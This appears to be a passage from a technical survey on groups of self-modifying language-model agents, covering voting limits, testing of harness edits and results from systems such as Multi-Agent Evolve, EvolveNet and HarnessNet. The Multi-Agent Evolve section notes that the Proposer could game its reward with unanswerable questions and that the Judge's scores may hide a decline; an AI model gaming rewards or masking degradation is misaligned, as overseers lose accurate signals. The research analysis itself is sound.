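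A majority vote can be more accurate than any single agent, but it gets every task right only if fewer than half of the agents fail on each task. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this on 55 software problems with 30 agents, which were five runs each of six setups built on two models from one company. A majority of the agents failed on 23 problems (42%), including at least one that no agent solved. The average agent failed on about 36%, which is within the margin of error of the vote's 42%. Agents built on more varied models might fail on different problems from one another, but the experiment did not test this.

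Consulting the same agents repeatedly has limits too. Suppose an orchestrator gives more weight in each round to the problems that are still unsolved, and each agent it consults must solve at least 60% of the problems by weight. If the best weighted vote of these agents fails on 10% of the problems, the theorem implies that they can meet this requirement for at most 115 rounds.

These limits hold for a fixed group of agents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent can raise its own limit by rewriting its harness, even if the model's weights stay fixed, though they assume the weights still set an ultimate ceiling. They propose an experiment to test whether harness changes raise the limit, but have not run it.

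### Re-testing, taking turns and joint tests

Agents that do interfere with each other can re-test their changes, take turns, or test changes together. The table shows how many tests each method takes if each of n agents proposes one change.

| Procedure | Tests | For ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent tests only its own change | n | 10 |
| All other agents also re-test after each change | n² | 100 |
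| Agents take turns, with one gate for the group | n, one after another | 10 |
| One joint test of all the changes | 1 | 1 |
| A joint test of every combination of changes | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,023 |

Re-testing shows an agent whether its earlier edit still helps on its new tasks. In the example with a shift of 0.05, the agent would find that the edit now lowers its performance by up to 0.07, and could undo it. But undoing an edit may also shift the other agents' tasks and require more tests. The two agents that each chose 0 or 1 cycled forever because both kept undoing their changes at the same time.

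Each re-test also needs new data. Cai and colleagues require an agent to collect its recorded tasks again after every accepted edit, because the old records show where the previous version failed and were already used to select the new one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasional re-tests with a longer time limit, which would expose updates that give up slow successes for fast ones. It is an open question how much the true score can fall between re-tests if the agent adapts its proposals to their schedule.

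The theorem about certified gains holds again if the agents take turns and share one score. The group then counts as a single agent whose harness contains all the agents' code, which Cai and colleagues' definition allows. Each edit must pass the same gate, which must test it with the current versions of all the other agents. No agent may change anything between the test and the adoption. As with sequential policy updates, each accepted edit then raises the shared score if the outside tasks stay the same.

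The main drawback of taking turns is that it is slow. If a test takes a day, ten agents can each make a change only once every ten days. Longer runs also need larger samples, because the gate's error probabilities across all steps must add up to a small total. Dividing a total of 5% equally among 100 steps more than doubles the sample needed for each estimate. Taking turns also doesn't help agents with opposed goals, such as the players of matching pennies, and it can miss improvements that require two agents to change at once.

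A joint test can find such improvements, because it compares the group with all the proposed changes to the group with none of them. One test is enough to decide whether to adopt the whole set. But a single harmful change can make an otherwise good set fail, or be adopted because the good changes outweigh it. Finding the best combination may require testing every combination, as Wen and colleagues' method does for trust-region steps. For ten agents, that means 1,023 tests, each needing almost three times as much data as a single test would to keep the total error probability at 5%. Testing only the 45 pairs would require less testing, but could miss conflicts that arise only when three agents change together.

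The agents also have to agree on what the joint test should measure. If they have different goals, a set of changes may raise the total reward while lowering one agent's reward, which gives that agent a reason to reject it. The impossibility theorem applies even if the agents share a goal, because a group of programs can act as a single program. A joint test that always reaches a decision will therefore accept some bad sets of changes or reject some good ones, unless the group limits what the test measures or which changes its members can propose.

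## Language-model agents that change at the same time

Developers now run groups of language-model agents that change at the same time, either by training the models' weights or by editing the agents' harnesses. Their experiments measure benchmark scores over a limited number of updates, mostly in a single run, so they can show that a group improves or collapses, but not that it converges.

### Three roles with one set of weights

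In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model in three roles. The Proposer writes questions, the Solver answers them, and the Judge scores both the questions and the answers without an answer key. At each step, a single update changes the model for all three roles.

Let Q be the Judge's score for a question, v its score for the Solver's answer, and F a score for putting the output in the required format. All three lie between 0 and 1. The rewards are:

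- Proposer: (Q + (1 − v) + F)/3, where v is averaged over several answers
- Solver: (v + F)/2
- Judge: F.

The Proposer earns more when the Solver does badly, so it could gain by asking questions that nobody can answer. Q is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the Judge recognises such questions. With F = 1, a perfectly clear question on which the Solver averages 0.5 earns the Proposer 0.83. An unanswerable question, with v = 0, earns less than that only if the Judge gives it a Q below 0.5. The system also keeps questions with Q below 0.7 out of its pool. The Judge's reward depends only on format, so no reward directly favours accurate scores.

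The roles share one set of weights but have different payoffs. Each role's part of the update counts only how that role's outputs affect its own reward. When the Solver improves, for example, the Proposer's reward falls, but the Solver's part of the update ignores this. The combined update is therefore not, in general, the gradient of any single score, and the guarantees for agents with a common payoff don't apply.

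Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, and tested it on 22 benchmarks. Its average score rose from 55.3 to 59.9 in the best variant, which started with 967 existing questions but no answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions with their answers lowered the average to 53.9. But on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, the best variant's score fell from 39.8 to 35.5.

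Chen and colleagues also left out each role's training in turn:

| Roles trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3 |
| All three | 59.9 |
| All but the Solver | 57.8 |
| All but the Proposer | 57.9 |
| All but the Judge | 57.2 |

More than half the gain on the question-answering benchmarks remains even when the Solver isn't trained. Training the other two roles changes the Solver too, because all three use the same weights. The experiment therefore can't show how one agent would learn if the others stayed fixed.

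### How long the improvement lasts

Chen and colleagues report that performance improved for more than 250 training steps, each with a batch of 128. They compare this with R-Zero, another 2025 system, in which a challenger and a solver train each other. R-Zero's developers reported improvement over three iterations, which totaled 15 steps for the challenger and 45 for the solver at the same batch size.

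R-Zero's reported run was shorter, but that doesn't show it would have failed after 45 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute their longer run to high-quality questions and the interaction of the three roles. But they found that the process stayed stable when any one role was left untrained, so stability doesn't seem to depend on all three roles learning at once.

The filter on questions matters more. Without it, low-quality questions enter the pool and serve as examples for new ones, and the average score falls to 56.2. When both the filter and the format rewards are removed, the Proposer sometimes writes a description of its task instead of a question, and the Judge gives several scores at once. The system then often falls back on a neutral score. If every output received that score, the model would have nothing to learn from and would stop changing, so it would converge without improving.

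The roles can also drift towards the wrong task. With poorly chosen prompts and settings, the Proposer may write only open-ended writing exercises. Chen and colleagues report that performance on most benchmarks then gets worse. The group's internal rewards may not reveal this decline, because the Judge may still score the exercises and answers highly.

### Merging edits made for different users

Agents that edit harnesses can also interfere with each other, even if they never meet while working. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveNet*, study users who share one harness but have different tasks, such as questions about different databases. Each round has four steps:

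1. Every user's agent starts from the same harness and edits a copy to fix failures on that user's tasks. It keeps the copy only if it scores at least as well on those tasks as the original.
2. A language model on a central server compares the copies with the original, reads records of how they performed, and merges the useful edits.
3. The server tests the merged harness on separate validation tasks. It accepts the harness if it solves at least as many tasks as the current one, and otherwise revises it once and tests again. If the second test fails too, the server keeps the current harness.
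4. The server sends the accepted harness to all users for the next round.

These agents are self-modifying because the same model solves the tasks, proposes the edits and merges them. However, they influence each other only through the shared harness.

Useful edits conflict because different tasks need different behaviour. One agent may strengthen an answer check that another removes. An edit to a shared prompt may help with one database and mislead the model on others. Edits to different parts of the code can also conflict by changing the same stored data or the order in which the program runs its steps.

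To limit such conflicts, the merging model has to apply an edit everywhere if it seems generally useful, restrict it to one type of task if the evidence comes only from that type, and reject it if it merely encodes particular answers. In one merge, code for retrying failed programs went into the shared harness, while an analysis of table structure ran only on tasks that use the Python library Pandas.

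The table compares the merged harness with the original and with a simpler method, which gives every agent the copy with the best validation score after each round. The last column counts tasks solved by merging or by the simpler method, but not by both.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original | Best copy | Merged | Only merged / only best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (database queries) | 150 | 57.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 9 / 7 |
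| DS-1000 (data science) | 200 | 55.5% | 59.5% | 68.5% | 33 / 15 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 30 | 33.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 7 / 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 40 | 37.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 8 / 2 |
| ClawEval (office work) | 30 | 65.8 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 17 / 8 |

(ClawEval gives partial credit, so its last column counts tasks that scored higher and tasks that scored lower.) The merged harness came first on all five benchmarks, but its lead on BIRD could easily be due to chance. With another model, that lead was again tiny, at 72.7% against 72.0%.

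These comparisons mix the effect of merging with differences in the edits each method discovered, so Nie and colleagues also applied several methods to the same five final copies on DS-1000. Sending each task to the copy specialised in its library solved 64.0% of tasks. Merging the edits without restrictions solved 66.5%, and merging them with restrictions solved 68.5%.

Interference is easiest to see on the 24 tasks that use Scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The original harness solved 11 of them, and the specialised copies solved 15. Merging the copies without restrictions reduced the number to 11, while merging them with restrictions gave 14. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with edits for other libraries cancelling the gains on these tasks and restrictions recovering most of them.

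Merging can also combine gains from different copies. In one comparison, the five copies newly solved 20 DS-1000 test tasks between them, but no single copy solved more than 12. The merged harness solved 18 of the 20, plus two that no copy had solved.

### When useful edits add up

Nie and colleagues also give a condition under which combined edits are certain to help. Let g(i) be the gain from adding edit i alone to the current harness. Let β(i, j) bound how much adding edit j can reduce the gain from edit i, whatever other edits the harness contains. Adding a whole set of edits then raises the score by at least

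Σ g(i) − Σ β(i, j),

where the second sum runs over all pairs in the set. The proof adds the edits one at a time. Each contributes its own gain, less at most β for every edit already added, and each pair counts once.

For the two agents that chose 0 or 1 and shared a payoff, either agent gains 1 by switching alone from (0,0), and β is 3. The formula gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which is the change in their payoff when both switch.

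If scores lie between 0 and 1, β(i, j) never needs to exceed twice the share of tasks that both edits affect. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which either edit alone fixes a task but the two together leave it failing, so the second edit loses 1 where it would have gained 1 alone. Suppose each edit alone gains 0.03 and each pair overlaps on 0.5% of tasks, so β is 0.01. Five edits have 10 pairs, so they are guaranteed to gain at least 0.15 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. Ten edits have 45 pairs, so the guarantee falls to 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15.

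Edits restricted to different types of task can't reduce each other's gains, as long as the restriction confines all of an edit's effects, including changes to prompts or stored data that other code will read. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that telling the merging model to restrict an edit doesn't ensure this. Their experiments don't measure β, so the theorem can't be used to certify the merged harnesses.

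Of the experiments in this section, EvolveNet comes closest to directly testing whether individual guarantees combine. Each agent's selection rule ensures that its edits don't lower its score on its own recorded tasks. The merge replaces that guarantee with a joint test on the validation tasks. It retained 18 of 20 gains, which suggests that much of the benefit survives, but a direct test would check every agent's guarantee again after the merge and relate any failures to measured interactions.

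The joint test is not very reliable. On DS-1000, the best copy scored 69% on the validation tasks and the merged harness only 63%, but the merged harness scored nine points higher on the test tasks. Accepting ties also mattered. Nie and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions with a rule that required a strict improvement, and the final test score fell from 68.5% to 61.5% on DS-1000 and from 66.7% to 50.0% on LiveCodeBench. The stricter rule rejected changes that made no difference on the validation tasks but helped elsewhere. The replay doesn't include the different edits the agents might have found after those rejections.

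### Feedback passed from agent to agent

In EvolveNet, each agent works on its own tasks. In *HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026), agents work on the same task in layers, and each agent uses the outputs of the layer before it. Each agent has its own harness and its own optimizer, a separate coding agent that edits the harness. The optimizers never change, so the agents can't modify the process that modifies them.

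After a batch of failed tasks, the optimizers work backwards through the layers. The last agent's optimizer receives the result from the environment, edits that agent's harness and writes feedback for each agent in the layer before. Those agents' optimizers do the same with the feedback they receive, and so on back to the first layer. Each optimizer has access only to its own agent's records and the feedback sent to it, so the method suits agents that can't share private information.

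The order resembles that of sequential updates, since each optimizer's feedback accounts for its own latest edit. But all the optimizers use records from before the round, and none tests its edit with the new versions of the other agents. Agents in the same layer also change at the same time. The scheme is therefore closer to sequential policy updates that all use one old batch of data than to ones that collect new data before each turn. Written feedback may correct for some of the changes, but nothing bounds the remaining error.

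Qiu and colleagues tested one, two and four agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. ALFWorld scores are the share of tasks solved, and WebShop scores measure how well the purchase matches the request.

| Benchmark | Agents | Model | Model without harness | Initial harnesses | Selected harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 56.9% | 22.0% | 78.0% |
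| ALFWorld | 2 | Qwen3.8-27B | 56.9% | 62.4% | 85.3% |
| ALFWorld | 4 | Qwen3.5-9B | 11.9% | 16.5% | 69.7% |
| WebShop | 1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.567 | 0.556 | 0.695 |
| WebShop | 2 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.567 | 0.552 | 0.589 |
| WebShop | 4 | Gemma 4 (8B) | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.588 |

Edits improved every system, but some initial harnesses were much worse than no harness, which left a lot of room for improvement. Adding a second agent raised scores on ALFWorld but lowered them on WebShop, where a single agent with the same model scored 0.695 and two agents scored 0.589.

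Some rounds made performance worse. HarnessNet has no acceptance gate, so it adopts every round's edits. Qiu and colleagues choose one of the saved versions at the end. In the two-agent ALFWorld run, one round of edits reduced the validation tasks solved from 30 to 20 out of 42, and the next raised the number to 36. With four agents on WebShop, the validation score peaked at 0.617 after two rounds and never exceeded 0.551 in the next five.

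Such drops were just as common with one agent as with several. The validation score fell after 5 of 17 rounds with one agent, 2 of 12 with two, and 4 of 14 with four. An edit can therefore do unexpected damage without interference from other agents.

Qiu and colleagues also replaced the four separate optimizers with a single one that saw everything and edited all four harnesses together. Both methods started from the same harnesses and had seven rounds. On WebShop, the single optimizer did slightly better, at 0.605 against 0.588. On ALFWorld, the separate optimizers reached 69.7% and the single one only 45.0%. But the 45.0% comes from testing the last version, which had solved 18 of the 42 validation tasks. An earlier version had solved 25, so the real difference may be smaller.

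Each separate optimizer generally has less to read than the single one, but together they can read more. In the first ALFWorld round, the four optimizers read about 22.6 million tokens (pieces of text) in total, compared with 10.5 million for the single one. They also have to wait for each other. In the second round, the three layers took about 94 minutes one after another, even with the two middle agents working in parallel, while the single optimizer took 34 minutes.

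### Parts of one agent that interfere

Most measurements of how harness changes combine come from a single agent, so they don't show how several agents affect each other. But parts of one harness can interfere with each other for the same reasons as separate agents.

In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten rounds of automatic edits to a coding agent's harness raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then added each part of the final harness separately to the original. The table shows the resulting changes in success rate, in percentage points. (Middleware is code that runs between the model and its tools.)

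| Part added | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | +5.6 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Sum of the four | +8.8 | +18.1 | −0.1 |
| All four together | +7.3 | +10.0 | +1.6 |

Lin and colleagues point out that the three positive gains add up to 11.1 points, while the full harness gains only 7.3. But the full harness also contains the system prompt, which lowers the score by 2.3 points on its own. With the prompt included, the separate effects add up to 8.8 points. That is 1.5 points more than the full harness gains, a difference of little more than one task.

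The evidence of interference is stronger on the medium tasks, where gains of 18.1 points shrink to 10.0 when the parts are combined. Lin and colleagues suggest that the memory, middleware and prompt all make the agent check its work at the end, so the combined harness wastes steps on repeated checks. On the hard tasks, memory alone beats the full harness by ten points. The other three parts each lower the score on their own, so interaction isn't needed to explain this gap.

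The same study shows how hard it is to foresee interference. Before each round, the agent that edits the harness predicted which tasks its edits would fix and which they might break. It foresaw 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the breakages. Only 11.8% of its warnings of a breakage were correct, about twice the rate expected from random guesses. This agent could read the whole harness and the records of its performance, whereas an agent whose edits affect other agents may have much less information about them.

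In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The parts were fixed, with no self-modification. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five parts. Both scores are averages over ten random seeds, and tool use alone did better in eight of them.

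It's less clear how much of this loss comes from interactions. Liu found that a model in which each part adds or subtracts a fixed amount explained 92% of the variation between the 32 combinations. Adding interactions between pairs made its predictions for new combinations worse. But the simpler model fits well in large part because tool use has such a large effect. Combinations with tool use averaged 0.204, and the rest averaged 0.043. Liu's estimates of each part's average contribution imply a loss of only about 0.013 from adding the other four parts to tool use. The actual loss was 0.056, which suggests that these parts do more harm in combination with tool use than they do on average.

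The best combination also depends on the task and the model. Tool use, reasoning and reflection together solved 43% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 22% for tool use alone and 24% for all five parts. With a larger Llama model, adding reflection to tool use raised the HotpotQA score instead of lowering it. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all the combinations tested scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Such interference may therefore matter less for more capable models, though Liu used ten seeds only for the smallest Llama model.

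A part that helps at first can also become harmful later. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared three methods for an agent to edit itself, including Lin and colleagues' method. They saved versions of each agent during a run and tested them on tasks the agent had not used for its edits. Some useful versions got worse again with later edits, and frequent edits didn't always improve results on new tasks.

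The method of Lin and colleagues was the only one to improve performance on the validation tasks, new tasks of the same kind and tasks from other fields. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it benefits from being able to edit more of the harness, but warn that this freedom makes mistakes more damaging, because one bad edit can affect many unrelated tasks. Their evaluation also repeats earlier tasks to detect lost abilities.

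### Edits based on old versions

EvolveNet's agents all start each round from the same version and wait until the server has merged their edits. This makes the edits easy to compare but leaves the agents idle for most of the round. With five users on BIRD, parallel searches were 3.96 times as fast as the same searches one after another, but the whole round was only 1.81 times as fast. These figures imply that merging and testing took about 2.7 times as long as the parallel searches.

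The agents could start on their next edits while they wait. This is called asynchronous evolution, and it means an edit may arrive after the version it was written for has been replaced. The edit may then refer to a function or setting that no longer exists. It may also merge without any visible conflict but behave differently in the new code.

The bound on interactions from Nie and colleagues shows how much of an edit's benefit can disappear in the meantime. Suppose edit i had a gain of g(i) when its author tested it, and the server has since adopted a set of other edits. Its gain in the current version is then at least

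g(i) − Σ β(i, j),

where the sum runs over the edits adopted since the test. With a gain of 0.03 and a β of 0.01 for each newer edit, edit i is certain not to lower the score if at most three others have gone in first. After a fourth, it could lower the score by 0.01. What matters in this bound is how many edits the server has adopted and how much they overlap with edit i, not how much time has passed.

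Parts whose joint update is a contraction can settle despite long delays, because each update brings them closer to a common solution. Program edits generally lack this property, so an old edit can be as harmful as a new one.

A server can avoid this by testing each late edit against the current version before adopting it. If the server adopts another edit during the test, it has to restart the test because the version has changed. The group still makes progress, since a test restarts only when the server has adopted another edit. But an agent whose tests are slow may rarely complete one without a restart. If the server adopts other edits at independent random times, averaging three during each of the agent's tests, only about 5% of those tests finish without one.
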